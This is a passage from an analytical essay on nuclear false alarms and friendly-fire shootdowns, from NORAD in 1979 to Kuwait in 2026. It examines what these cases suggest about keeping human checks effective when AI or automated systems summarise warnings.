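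Staff at all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. According to Hart and Goldwater, they did so because the sensors had detected nothing, the missile counts did not follow the sequence of a real attack, and different command posts were receiving different numbers.

The failed circuit would have done less harm if NORAD had designed its messages differently. To check that its lines were open, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message in the same format as an attack report, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The circuit changed some of the zeros to 2s. NORAD also had no display of its outgoing messages, so its officers could not see the false reports that the other command posts were receiving.

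Some precautions continued after staff had dismissed the warning. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference partly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But the call also started standard protective steps, and the Pacific Command's flying command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no attack. A White House fact sheet at the National Security Archive records that the president's emergency command aircraft taxied into position, then stopped when the missiles disappeared from the Pentagon's screens.

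Three days later, engineers ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. They reproduced it, and SAC's bomber crews started their engines again. This time staff handled the alarm below the level of a threat assessment conference, and the president's aircraft stayed where it was, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980). Each alarm lasted about three minutes, according to a State Department memo, *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack* (Bartholomew, 1980).

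### The night call to Brzezinski

Sources disagree about which of these alarms led to one of the best-known stories of the Cold War. Robert Gates, a former White House aide who later ran the CIA, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report that about 250 Soviet missiles had been launched. Brzezinski asked for confirmation. Odom called back with a figure of 2,200, and Brzezinski prepared to telephone Carter. One minute before he planned to make that call, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. Gates attributed the alarm to an exercise tape, which points to November 1979, and the National Security Archive's 2012 account accepts that date. A New Yorker article quoted by Boing Boing (2016) places the calls on 3 June 1980 and gives the numbers as 220 and 2,200.

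The evidence favours June over November. The June alarm began at 2:26 a.m. *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan's history of nuclear accidents, puts the November alarm at 8:50 a.m. Odom also wrote that he had monitored the June conference call overnight and found it "eerie". The numbers 220 and 2,200 contain only 2s and zeros, as the faulty circuit's output would. This evidence does not prove that the calls took place as Gates described them.

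Memories of a third alarm may have become mixed in. At 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon put Odom himself on a conference call about a missile that a radar had reported off Oregon. *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979) notes that the duty officer should technically have brought in Brzezinski and the defence secretary. The officer held back because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. The radar had picked up a rocket body falling out of orbit.

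If the June date is right, Brzezinski came within a minute of calling the president about a warning that staff at the command posts were already rejecting. In his first two calls, Odom told Brzezinski the missile counts but not the staff's doubts.

### Stanislav Petrov, September 1983

In 1983 Soviet leaders were unusually ready to believe in an American attack. Since 1981 the KGB's "main objective" had been not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike, according to a speech by its chairman, Yuri Andropov, published by the National Security Archive (2018). By 1983 Andropov led the country. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and relations with Washington worsened further.

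Early on 26 September, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow that received data from the new Oko warning satellites. The system reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more, and gave the warning its highest reliability rating. The false alarm was caused by sunlight reflecting off high clouds, which reached a satellite at an angle that made it resemble rocket exhaust.

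Petrov later said that he decided in about five minutes, while the missiles would have taken half an hour to arrive. He thought that an American first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he distrusted the warning system, which he believed had gone into service too early. Ground radars did not confirm the launches, but this was weak evidence at first because real missiles would still have been below the radars' horizon.

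Petrov said he telephoned his superiors and reported a false alarm, though he privately thought the chances that it was one were about even. He also said the computers had already alerted the General Staff automatically because they had registered several launches. His call could therefore correct the warning but not stop it from going up the chain of command.

It is unclear how much depended on Petrov's decision. He is often credited with preventing a nuclear war, but in 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations argued that neither the Soviet Union nor the United States would have decided to use nuclear weapons on data from a single system. No published log or recording shows what Petrov told his superiors or what they would have done without his report. By his own account, they reprimanded him for failing to fill in the log during the alarm.

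### The Norwegian rocket, January 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a four-stage rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. A Russian early-warning radar detected it. Its speed and early path resembled those of a Trident missile from an American submarine. Russian planners had long feared that one such missile, exploding high above the country, could blind their radars before a larger attack. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crew.

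A missile from a submarine in those waters could have reached Moscow in little more than ten minutes. The warning reached the top of the chain of command, and officers activated the briefcases that connect the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff to the nuclear command system. After several minutes of tracking, the radar crew could see that the rocket was heading away from Russia. It fell into the sea near Spitsbergen, as planned.

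President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Some Western analysts concluded that Russia had come within minutes of a launch. Others suspect that Yeltsin exaggerated a routine notification while the war in Chechnya was going badly for him. Russia was in no political crisis with the West, and its satellites showed no attack from American missile fields. The alarm went further up the chain of command than any of the American ones, but nobody has produced evidence that Yeltsin considered ordering a strike.

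| Episode | Warning and cause | Time | Highest level reached | Precautions | Grounds for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-59, 1962 | Gunfire and searchlights from US forces signalling to the submarine | A minute or two | The captain | Order to dive and ready the torpedo (disputed) | Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling |
| NORAD, November 1979 | Test scenario on the live display | Under 6 minutes to resolve | Threat assessment conference | Fighters and the president's command aircraft took off | Satellites and radars showed no attack |
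| NORAD, June 1980 | Faulty circuit changed zeros to 2s | About 3 minutes each | Threat assessment conference; perhaps Brzezinski | Bomber crews started engines; Pacific command post took off | No sensor data; random and inconsistent counts |
| Petrov, 1983 | Sunlight on clouds | About 5 minutes for his decision, of a 30-minute flight | General Staff | Alert sent upward automatically | Only five missiles; a new and distrusted system |
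| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | Research rocket resembling a Trident | Little more than 10 minutes | President Yeltsin | Nuclear briefcases activated | Rocket heading away from Russia |

### Would the same checks work on a merged summary?

In both NORAD alarms, officers found the error by comparing NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors. A fusion program with access to both could detect the contradiction faster than people did. But it could also resolve the contradiction before the officer saw it, for example by using NORAD's more detailed picture, and leave the officer nothing to compare. Officers can keep making this check only if some sensor data reach them without passing through the program.

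In June 1980, staff saw two missiles on their displays, then many, then none, then missiles of another kind. A language model could accurately summarise these random numbers as "multiple launches reported, numbers uncertain", but the approver would then not see why the reports were absurd. The displays also differed between command posts, and those differences would be lost if every post received the same summary.

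After the June alarms, SAC required its duty officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's data with the direct feeds before alerting the bomber force. Previously, the officer had alerted the force on any sign of attack. Software could do the comparison well, provided it showed the officer any disagreement. NORAD and the other command posts also opened a permanent voice line. Brzezinski told Carter in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* that the line would allow staff to override false computer warnings more quickly, but a voice line helps only if the person at the other end is looking at different evidence.

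Petrov's case is the closest to an AI-assisted warning, because a computer had already interpreted the signals and rated its conclusion as highly reliable. Petrov still doubted the warning, partly because he knew how new the system was. An officer who knew only the reliability rating would have had less reason to disagree. Petrov also thought five missiles were too few for a real attack, which an officer could have noticed from any summary that included the number.

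But the size of an apparent attack is a weak test of whether a warning is real. In 1983 a handful of missiles seemed too few to be real, while in 1995 a single missile was alarming because it might be the start of a larger strike. Political context is no more dependable. It gave Russian officers a reason for calm in 1995, but a model that accounted for the tensions of 1983 would have rated an attack as more likely.

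AI might have prevented the 1995 alarm. Russia already had Norway's notice of the launch, and software that searched government records for announced launches could have shown it to the radar crew. A program that only compared the rocket's path with those of known missiles would probably have made matters worse by reporting a close match to a Trident. The rocket's changing course ended the alarm, and that clue would remain useful if the crew could still see the track itself.

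On B-59, a second officer helped because he saw something the captain had missed. If two officers had instead read the same summary, "aircraft firing, explosions close by", they might both have agreed that they were under attack, and requiring both to consent would have added very little protection.

### Did the system work?

Brown told Carter that the 1979 alarm had exposed mistakes but that "the systems worked as designed", because separate warning paths and good human judgement had stopped the errors from spreading. Hart and Goldwater similarly concluded that in June 1980 the machinery had produced false information but people had evaluated it correctly, and that many more steps stood between starting a bomber's engines and sending it to attack. Bartholomew compared the computer to a burglar alarm and said it had no direct role in decisions to retaliate.

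NORAD also seems to have learned from the 1979 alarm. No fighters took off in June 1980, and by that autumn NORAD had a separate testing facility, which it had lacked the money for before the 1979 alarm. GAO, Congress's auditor, later put the cost of fixing the chip and the test procedures and facilities at more than $16 million. It judged the alarms more harshly than the senators did, telling Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

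In *The Limits of Safety*, Sagan drew on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems where parts interact in complicated ways and people have little time to intervene. Adding safeguards does not necessarily help, because each one adds parts that can fail. A safeguard can also hide faults elsewhere and may encourage people to take more risks.

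His most striking example concerns the warning radar at Thule in Greenland. SAC worried that it might mistake a communications failure there for a Soviet attack, so it kept a nuclear-armed bomber flying nearby to check. In January 1968 one of these bombers crashed on the sea ice a few miles from the base. If it had crashed into the base, or if one of its bombs had exploded, the radar and the bomber could have gone silent together, as they would have in an attack, and SAC could have made the mistake the bomber was there to prevent.

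The June 1980 alarms fit his argument closely. A message meant to show that the lines worked produced the false attack warning, the search for the fault produced another alarm, and a conference called to calm the situation contributed to the launch of an aircraft. Human judgement prevented further escalation, as Brown said it would, but the safeguards still created new signals that Soviet officers might have detected and misread.

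Sagan also doubted that such organisations learn enough, since officials tended to blame a cheap chip or one careless person instead of the design. The documents give him some support. After the 1979 alarm, the State Department adviser Marshal Shulman wrote that a "complacency" about false alerts disturbed him. In June 1980 Odom, in *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, urged Brzezinski to set up an outside commission because the military could not be left to review the problem alone. A memo in the White House file, reprinted in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1977–1980, Volume IV, National Security Policy*, opposed a study and warned of "debates we cannot win".

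The two sides partly answer different questions. Brown and the senators asked whether people caught these errors, and people did catch them. Sagan asked whether the same organisation would keep producing errors in new combinations, including during a crisis. His question matters more to anyone about to change the system, because the checks that worked in 1979 depended on particular arrangements, such as the direct sensor feeds, that a later upgrade could remove without anyone intending to weaken safety.

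### Why averted disasters cannot settle the argument

Five alarms without a nuclear launch are weak evidence about the risk in the next one. Suppose each alarm had the same independent chance, *q*, of ending in a launch. The chance that all five end safely is then (1 − q)⁵, which is 95 per cent if *q* is 1 per cent and still 59 per cent if *q* is 10 per cent. It does not fall to 5 per cent until *q* reaches about 45 per cent. The record could therefore reflect either a system that almost never fails or a great deal of luck.

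NORAD's 999 possible threats between 1977 and 1983 also ended without a launch, but most never looked like a mass attack, so they provide little evidence about the next alarm that does. The same calculation on all 999 gives an upper limit of about 0.3 per cent per alarm, which only appears to narrow the range for alarms that look like a mass attack.

The record of false alarms is also subject to a *selection effect*. If one of these alarms had led to a full-scale nuclear war, there might be no historians left to record it, so survivors will always find a history of averted disasters, whether the risk was small or large. The effect is weaker for limited accidents, since a single mistaken launch that stopped short of general war would probably have left plenty of witnesses. The absence of any known launch of that kind is therefore evidence for the safeguards, though secrecy complicates this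 inference, as the B-59 incident stayed out of the press for more than 30 years.

Near misses are more useful as evidence of how things can fail than of how often safeguards will work. The June 1980 alarms show that a direct feed from the sensors can expose a fault downstream of all of them, but not how often a tired officer will look at that feed.

None of the five episodes involved a real attack, so an officer who dismissed every warning would have been right all five times. The episodes therefore also provide no evidence about how often officers would fail to recognise a real attack. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the controllers who handled the June 1980 episode so well could have recognised a genuine attack that began with the same stray data, but the answer is not known.

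## Wrong and missed engagements in air and sea defence

The record of air and sea defence, unlike the nuclear record, includes a failure to respond in time to a real attack. On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi jet flew towards the American frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf. The crew tracked it on radar and challenged it by radio, but left the ship's automatic close-in gun on standby and did not fire. Two Exocet missiles hit the ship and killed 37 sailors. Iraq called the attack a mistake. The US Navy's investigation found that the rules in force already allowed the captain to defend his ship.

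The United States revised its rules of engagement, the orders that set out when a force may fire. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that under the new version commanders "do not have to be shot at before responding". Less than 14 months later, an American cruiser operating under those rules in the same gulf shot down an airliner with about 290 people on board. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), which contains Crowe's comments, lists the attack on Stark among the influences on the cruiser's captain.

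### Iran Air 655, July 1988

The cruiser, USS Vincennes, had an Aegis combat system that merged radar tracks with other signals, showed them on consoles and large screens, and recorded them on tape. The tapes let Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, compare what the sensors had measured with what the crew remembered. Aegis tracked aircraft, but the crew had to judge what type they were. Only the captain, Will Rogers, and his tactical action officer had authority to release weapons.

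On the morning of 3 July 1988, Vincennes was firing at Iranian gunboats when an Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that served both airliners and fighters. The crew had reasons to expect an air attack. Iran had moved at least one F-14 fighter to the airfield the week before, and intelligence reports had warned of trouble around the Fourth of July. An Iranian patrol aircraft to the west was well placed to guide an attacker. The Airbus was also 27 minutes behind schedule.

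| Time (UTC) | Distance in nautical miles | What Aegis recorded | What the crew did or reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | 900 feet, transponder code 6760, of a type airliners use | Labelled the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 feet, same code | Reported an F-14 |
| 06:51 | 28 | 7,000 feet, climbing | Announced that they would fire at 20 miles unless it turned away |
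| 06:52 | 20 | About 10,000 feet, climbing | Captain decided to wait |
| After 06:53:45 | 15 and closing | Above 11,000 feet, climbing | Reported that it was descending |
| 06:54:05 | About 11 | Above 12,000 feet, climbing, 380 knots | Captain turned the firing key |
| 06:54:22 | 10 | 12,950 feet, climbing | First of two missiles left the ship |
| 06:54:43 | 8 | 13,500 feet | First missile hit |

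Warships identify aircraft partly by sending a radio query, which the aircraft's transponder answers with a code. All aircraft can send Mode III codes, but only military aircraft use Mode II. The F-14 report began at 06:50, when the identification supervisor saw a Mode II code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. His console picked up replies from a set distance, which he had to adjust by hand to follow a moving aircraft. He had left it set on Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds, so the reply probably came from a military aircraft on the ground there. Aegis itself never linked that code to the airliner.

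Within a minute, an operator had tagged the aircraft "F-14" on the large screens, and Rogers's air-warfare adviser had reported an F-14 to the task force commander. The commander agreed to the engagement, provided that Vincennes warned the aircraft first. He had no time to check the identification, so his approval did not independently confirm it.

A small readout in front of the air-warfare adviser correctly showed the aircraft's altitude rising, but he did not check it. The large screens Rogers was watching could not show altitude in real time. One crew member jumped up and said the aircraft was possibly an airliner, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. On the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, two operators recognised the aircraft as an Iranian civil flight, and their captain judged it no threat. The investigation's timeline shows no message passing that judgement to Vincennes.

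Rogers had also reorganised his team for the Gulf. He gave most of the air-defence work to the adviser beside him, whom he trusted highly. An officer who had not finished qualifying took the console of the ship's own air-defence coordinator. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, concluded that the new arrangement removed a double check on the reports reaching Rogers.

The weapons software imposed a delay. One operator requested a guidance radar more than 20 times without success, because the coordinator had not completed the authorisation sequence and kept pressing the wrong buttons. The coordinator found the right one three seconds after Rogers had turned the key. The sequence required the crew to select a weapon correctly but did not require them to recheck the target.

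### Scenario fulfilment

Fogarty consulted a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist because the testimony did not match the tapes. They suggested *scenario fulfilment*, in which people interpret new data as confirming an event they already expect, and reject or distort data that do not fit. The petty officer who coordinated tactical information had no doubt that the aircraft was an F-14. It was closing on the ship and ignoring warnings, so he would have expected it to dive next. He reported falling altitude whenever the voice circuit was free, by some accounts shouting, while his own console showed the altitude rising.

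Much of the remaining evidence fitted an airliner as well as an attacker. An F-14 pilot would have ignored the radio warnings, but an airline pilot busy with air traffic control might have missed them too, and could not have heard those sent on the military frequency. The aircraft was flying straight at Vincennes, but an airliner following its airway could have done the same, because the ship was a mile from the airway's centre. The ship detected no radar signals from the aircraft, which fitted a fighter concealing its approach but also a climbing Airbus, whose weather radar the ship was unlikely to pick up. The crew treated each item as another sign of attack, although by Bayes' rule, evidence that is about equally likely either way barely changes the odds.

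Altitude was the most useful evidence available, because a departing airliner climbs and an attacker may well dive, but the crew reported it wrongly.

A simpler slip could explain part of the error. According to the investigation, the petty officer may have swapped the figures for range and altitude, or called out only ranges, which others took for altitudes. The range was falling, so either mistake would have made the altitude seem to fall. Expectation would then explain only why nobody questioned him.

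Some of the false figures may also have entered the crew's memories afterwards. Several men recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet, which the airliner passed through as it fell, 33 seconds after the missile hit it. Three others supported the petty officer's account of a descent, though Crowe noted that they may not have formed that belief independently. The medical officers arrived after the formal hearing had closed, so scenario fulfilment remains an expert interpretation of one event. Experiments provide better evidence of how often people make this kind of mistake.

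The senior officers disagreed about whether the false reports of a descent caused Rogers to fire. Crist thought the last of these reports may have been pivotal. Fogarty wrote that he might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in Aegis. Crowe thought the altitude was unlikely to have been decisive, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked within the next nine miles. He argued that a captain in a gunfight had to treat an unknown aircraft as hostile until someone proved otherwise. All three found that Rogers had acted reasonably given the information he had.

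If Crowe was right, better reporting would not have saved the airliner, because the crew started by assuming it was hostile and no measurement they could make in four minutes would have proved otherwise. The assumption came from a standing instruction to treat every track originating in Iran as "unknown assumed enemy", including aircraft leaving an airport with regular civil flights. Crist ordered his staff to correct the instruction.

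The false picture also reached the public through Crowe's first statements, which described an aircraft diving between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, outside its normal air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* later compared these claims with Fogarty's findings, which contradicted both.

### The Patriot batteries, March and April 2003

The crew of the Vincennes misreported data that the ship's computer had recorded correctly, whereas in the Patriot cases the computer made the first mistake. Patriot is a ground-based system for shooting down missiles and aircraft. Its computer classifies each track by features such as speed and flight path. In semi-automatic mode, it recommends a target and a person decides whether to fire. In automatic mode, it fires at any track that meets its criteria unless a person stops it.

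At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to its base in Kuwait. According to The Register (2004), which drew on the British accident summary, the battery's computer had classified the jet as an incoming anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew queried the jet's transponder and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in what they believed was self-defence, killing both airmen.

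British investigators concluded that the Tornado's transponder had probably failed. They also found that Patriot's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were too broad for the threat in Iraq. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit, so the crew were operating alone and could not ask a headquarters with a wider view of the air traffic. Their training had covered how to recognise threats but not false alarms. If the crew had held fire a little longer, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet because of its changing flight path.

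A person approved the shot in the first case. In the second, on 2 April, two Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 flying back to its carrier and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to Paul Scharre's reconstruction in *Army of None*, the Patriot system had displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. The battery was in automatic mode, but its launchers were on standby and could not fire. An officer ordered the launchers to be made ready as a precaution, and the system then fired by itself.

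The officer had meant only to prepare for a decision, but in that mode the order authorised the system to fire. With a human on the loop, a crew can approve an engagement by doing nothing while the software runs. If they see no reason to object, they have approved it without weighing any evidence for it. The choices that matter come earlier, when someone selects the mode, sets the criteria and takes the launchers off standby, and whoever makes such a choice may not realise that it authorises a shot.

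In a third incident, a Patriot radar mistakenly tracked an American F-16, whose pilot attacked the radar. No one was hurt.

Friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles, which made these errors likely. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports that Patriots appear to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, compared the missile engagements with about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft, or more than 4,000 flights for each missile. Patriots shot down only about one friendly aircraft per 20,000 flights, but the two they hit made up 18 per cent of the 11 objects they shot down.

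According to SpaceNews, the board concluded that Patriot had too much autonomy and that its troops should have had more say in choosing targets. It also blamed poor identification equipment and the failure to combine Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors. Giving operators more control would require changes to software, displays and training. In a passage quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, the board called the problem behind the shootdowns "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

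According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army had spent 12 years training Patriot control officers mainly to fight ballistic missiles, and their ability to track other air traffic had weakened. The briefing recommended renewed attention to that skill, better planning of voice and data links, and a way for air-defence controllers to speak directly to aircraft.

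These proposals belong together. Human operators chose the Tornado as a target, killing its crew, because they knew little beyond what the computer had told them. Giving isolated operators more authority would only have changed who made the mistake. A voice link to the battalion could have given them a reason to doubt what the screen showed. Without such a reason, operators are exposed to *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine's output, or the absence of a warning, over other available evidence.

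### Flight 752, January 2020

Early on 8 January 2020, Iran fired missiles at bases in Iraq used by American forces, and its air defenders prepared for retaliation. Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 left Tehran that morning with 176 people on board. Iran's air defence coordination centre had received the flight plan and the military had cleared the departure, according to WGBH's *Iranian Report Details Chain of Mistakes in Shooting Down Ukrainian Passenger Plane* (2020).

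One missile unit near the airport had moved, and its crew had not reset its direction finder to true north. The *Factual Report* by Iran's accident investigators puts the error at 107 degrees. At 02:43:56 UTC the operator detected a target at a bearing of 250 degrees, roughly southwest. Subtracting the error gives a true bearing of 143 degrees, the direction from which the airliner was approaching.

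By Iran's account, the operator tried to report the target at about 02:44:21, but the message never reached the coordination centre. He received no reply and fired at about 02:44:41. He fired a second missile about half a minute later, and everyone on board died.

In this situation, the operator's instructions required him to contact the centre, have the target verified and receive approval before firing. AIN's *Iran Says Air Defense System Failings Caused PS752 Shootdown* (2020) reports that firing without approval broke military procedure. But nothing in the launcher enforced the rule, so he could still fire by himself forty-five seconds after detecting what he took for an attack on the capital.

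Canada, which lost many citizens and residents on the flight, made its own assessment. *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752* accepts that a misalignment of about 105 degrees would have made the aircraft appear to come from the direction of Iraq. But the Canadian team thought the crew should have found such an error, since the unit had probably been operating for six hours. Its commanders very likely missed many chances to correct it. Other flights had left Tehran that morning, and comparing any of them with its known departure path would have exposed the fault.

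Much of the account still depends on information from Iran, whose forces fired. Iran has suggested that communications failed, and the Canadian team found no evidence that jamming was the cause. *Operator Action #1* notes that Iran has not said where the coordination centre was or where it sat in the chain of command. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Release of Iran's final safety investigation report into the downing of PS752* (2021) objects that Iran's investigators left out how commanders supervised units in the field and what the military had since done to prevent a repetition. The investigators had already said that military activities lay outside the scope of a civil accident inquiry. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the operator defied a working approval system or lacked one in practice.

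### USS Gettysburg and Kuwait

On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which also uses Aegis, fired at two American F/A-18s over the Red Sea as they returned to their carrier. One missile brought down the first jet, whose two crew members ejected and survived. A second missile narrowly missed the other jet. The ship had been defending the carrier group against attacks from Yemen, and its crew mistook the jets for anti-ship missiles. The Navy's investigation, released in December 2025, found that the captain's decision to fire was wrong given the information the ship had at the time. It also found that he had a poor grasp of the situation, that his crew did not challenge him forcefully enough, and that the ship had trained too little with the rest of the carrier group.

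Just over 14 months after that incident, both kinds of error occurred in Kuwait within a day. The United States and Israel had launched a war against Iran on 28 February 2026. At 7 a.m. on 1 March, American soldiers at Port Shuaiba took shelter in bunkers after alarms sounded. At about 9:38 a loudspeaker gave the all-clear, and they took off their helmets and went back to work. About 20 minutes later, an Iranian drone came through the roof of their command post and killed six of them.

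The Associated Press obtained the Army's report on the attack in December 2026. According to the agency's story in The Straits Times, *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026), the Army found that no radar or other defence had detected the drone and no alarm had sounded before it hit. An official told the agency that investigators had identified the drone as a jet-powered Shahed, according to The Times of Israel's *US Army probe finds Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait*.

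Giving the all-clear was also a decision based on unconfirmed information, though nobody had to authorise a shot. A quiet radar is evidence of safety only from threats it can detect. Suppose it would detect 99 per cent of ballistic missiles but only 20 per cent of low-flying drones. A quiet screen would then reduce the odds of an incoming missile to a hundredth of their earlier value, but the odds of an incoming drone only to four-fifths. A single "all clear" does not distinguish between the two threats. The published parts of the report do not explain who gave the all-clear or on what grounds.

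The Army concluded that "every effort" had been made to protect the troops, but some sworn statements in its own report conflict with this, including one from a soldier who knew of no air defence at the port. The only American air cover was a Patriot system that was near another base and poorly suited to stopping drones. International Business Times UK's *Army Inquiry Recommends No Disciplinary Action Over US Soldiers' Deaths in Kuwait* cites a Stars and Stripes report that the unit had asked for more protection against drones in the week before the attack and never received it. The Army had judged that the port's commercial role would deter an attack. Its inquiry was meant to establish facts, not to look for misconduct, and the heavily redacted report contains little about what should change.

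About 21 hours after the drone struck, three American F-15E fighters were shot down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected safely. Ryan's *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered* quotes Central Command's first statement, which blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses" during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. Press reports have since attributed the shots to the pilot of a Kuwaiti fighter. CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* (2026), citing unnamed sources, calls the incident Kuwaiti friendly fire. Central Command has not announced final findings, and nothing published so far shows that automation was to blame.

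### What slower firing changes

The obvious remedy after a wrongful shot is to make firing harder by requiring a longer wait or another approval. The table uses invented figures to show the effect of this remedy. In this example, 100 attackers and 10,000 harmless aircraft approach a ship over a long period, and all are unidentified at first.

| Rule | Attackers stopped | Attackers missed | Harmless aircraft hit |
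|---|---|---|---|
| One officer decides, and fires at 90% of attackers and 5% of harmless aircraft | 90 | 10 | 500 |
| A second officer must sign the same summary, and half the approvals come too late | 45 | 55 | 250 |
| The officer first checks independent data, which rule out 80% of the harmless targets and, wrongly, 10% of the attackers | 81 | 19 | 100 |

The second signature halves both the number of wrongful shots and the number of attackers stopped. The drop in wrongful shots would look like success in a review of shootdowns, but the crew would get the same result by ignoring half its targets at random, because the delay does nothing to separate attackers from airliners. The crew avoids about 5.6 wrongful shots for each additional attacker that gets through. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the losses from each kind of error.

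Checking independent data lets a few more attackers through, but it avoids 44 wrongful shots for each additional attacker let through. The benefit comes from the new information, and the time the check takes is a drawback.

The value of waiting also differed among the real cases. Rogers held his fire for well over a minute, as the aircraft closed from 20 miles to about 11, because it was giving off no radar signals. During that time he received the false report that it was descending. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado would probably have gained from waiting, because the jet was about to change course and the computer would have reacted. In the case of flight 752, the coordination centre had the useful information, so waiting would have helped only if the operator had held his fire while he kept trying to reach the centre.

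None of this would have helped at Port Shuaiba or on the Stark. Stark's crew needed a rule for what to do, and at what distance, if an approaching aircraft did not answer. An extra approval would have left them even less time. The soldiers at Port Shuaiba needed a sensor that could detect the drone or, failing that, an all-clear that listed the threats the radar could not rule out.

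## Experiments on deciding under time pressure and with machine advice

Fogarty had one crew and one set of tapes from the Vincennes, so he could not tell how often others in the same position would have made the same mistakes. Experimenters can show hundreds of people the same warning and change one feature at a time. But their experiments are less realistic, because the volunteers know that nobody will die and few have commanded a ship or a missile battery.

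### Stress and the options leaders think they have

For *The 1914 Case* (1965), the political scientist Ole Holsti studied a real crisis, using thousands of coded statements from the papers of European leaders in the weeks before the First World War. The coding recorded when a leader mentioned time pressure and whether he described a course of action as a choice or a necessity. As the crisis worsened, leaders mentioned time pressure more often. They also increasingly described their own options as closed, while believing that their opponents still had plenty. That combination is dangerous because each government then expects the other to back down.

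Holsti's *Crisis, Escalation, War* (1972) compares 1914 with the Cuban missile crisis. President Kennedy's advisers had about six days between learning of the missiles and his public announcement, and they spent the time arguing over options from diplomacy to invasion. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, later wrote that if they had needed to decide within 24 hours, they would have chosen a very different and riskier course.

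Holsti's evidence comes from two real crises rather than an experiment, and they differed in much more than the time available. A leader in 1914 might also have written that he had no choice, either to justify a decision or to frighten an opponent. The evidence concerns decisions made over days and weeks, so it is a weak guide to what a captain will do with four minutes.

### How experienced commanders decide

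Experienced people who have only minutes to decide may hardly compare options. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1986), the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues interviewed veteran fire commanders about 32 difficult incidents involving 156 decisions. In over 80 per cent of the decisions, the commander recognised the situation as a familiar type and took the action that usually went with it. The interviewers found signs that the commander had compared options side by side in fewer than 12 per cent.

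Klein called this *recognition-primed decision-making*. The commander matches a few cues to a familiar type of situation, which suggests an action and what to expect next. He imagines carrying out the action and, if he foresees a problem, adjusts it or considers another. These expectations protect him from error. In Klein's best-known case, a lieutenant pulled his crew out of a house because what looked like a kitchen fire was hotter and quieter than he expected. The floor then collapsed into a burning basement.

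Klein's group later found a similar pattern among officers on Aegis ships. Scenario fulfilment, which medical officers suggested as an explanation for the Vincennes shootdown, is the same process, except that the crew did not reconsider when the airliner climbed. An approver who reads "hostile fighter" in an AI summary gets the identification before seeing any cues. To notice a mismatch, the approver also needs to see the cues that might not fit, such as altitude.

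Interviews can mislead because commanders may remember their decisions as neater than they were. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Klein and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, a well-known critic of intuitive judgement, agreed that expert intuition is reliable only if a situation offers regular cues and people have practised with feedback. Fire commanders meet both conditions, and air-defence crews can partly meet them through exercises, but no president has had any feedback on judging a nuclear attack.

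### The Nuclear Biscuit

Sharon Weiner of American University and Moritz Kütt of the University of Hamburg built a virtual-reality simulation, the Nuclear Biscuit, to see what people do in the president's position. They collected data from Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington from September to December 2021, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security.

*A VR journey into the nuclear bunker offers chilling lessons* (D'Agostino, 2022) describes the start of a virtual-reality simulation. An alarm sounds, an officer takes the player to a secure room, and a clock starts counting down from 15 minutes. A voice from Strategic Command warns that the United States will lose all its land-based missiles if the player does not decide in time. The player sees three attack options, the smallest of which would cause 5 to 15 million casualties. If the player hesitates,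 the voice becomes more insistent.

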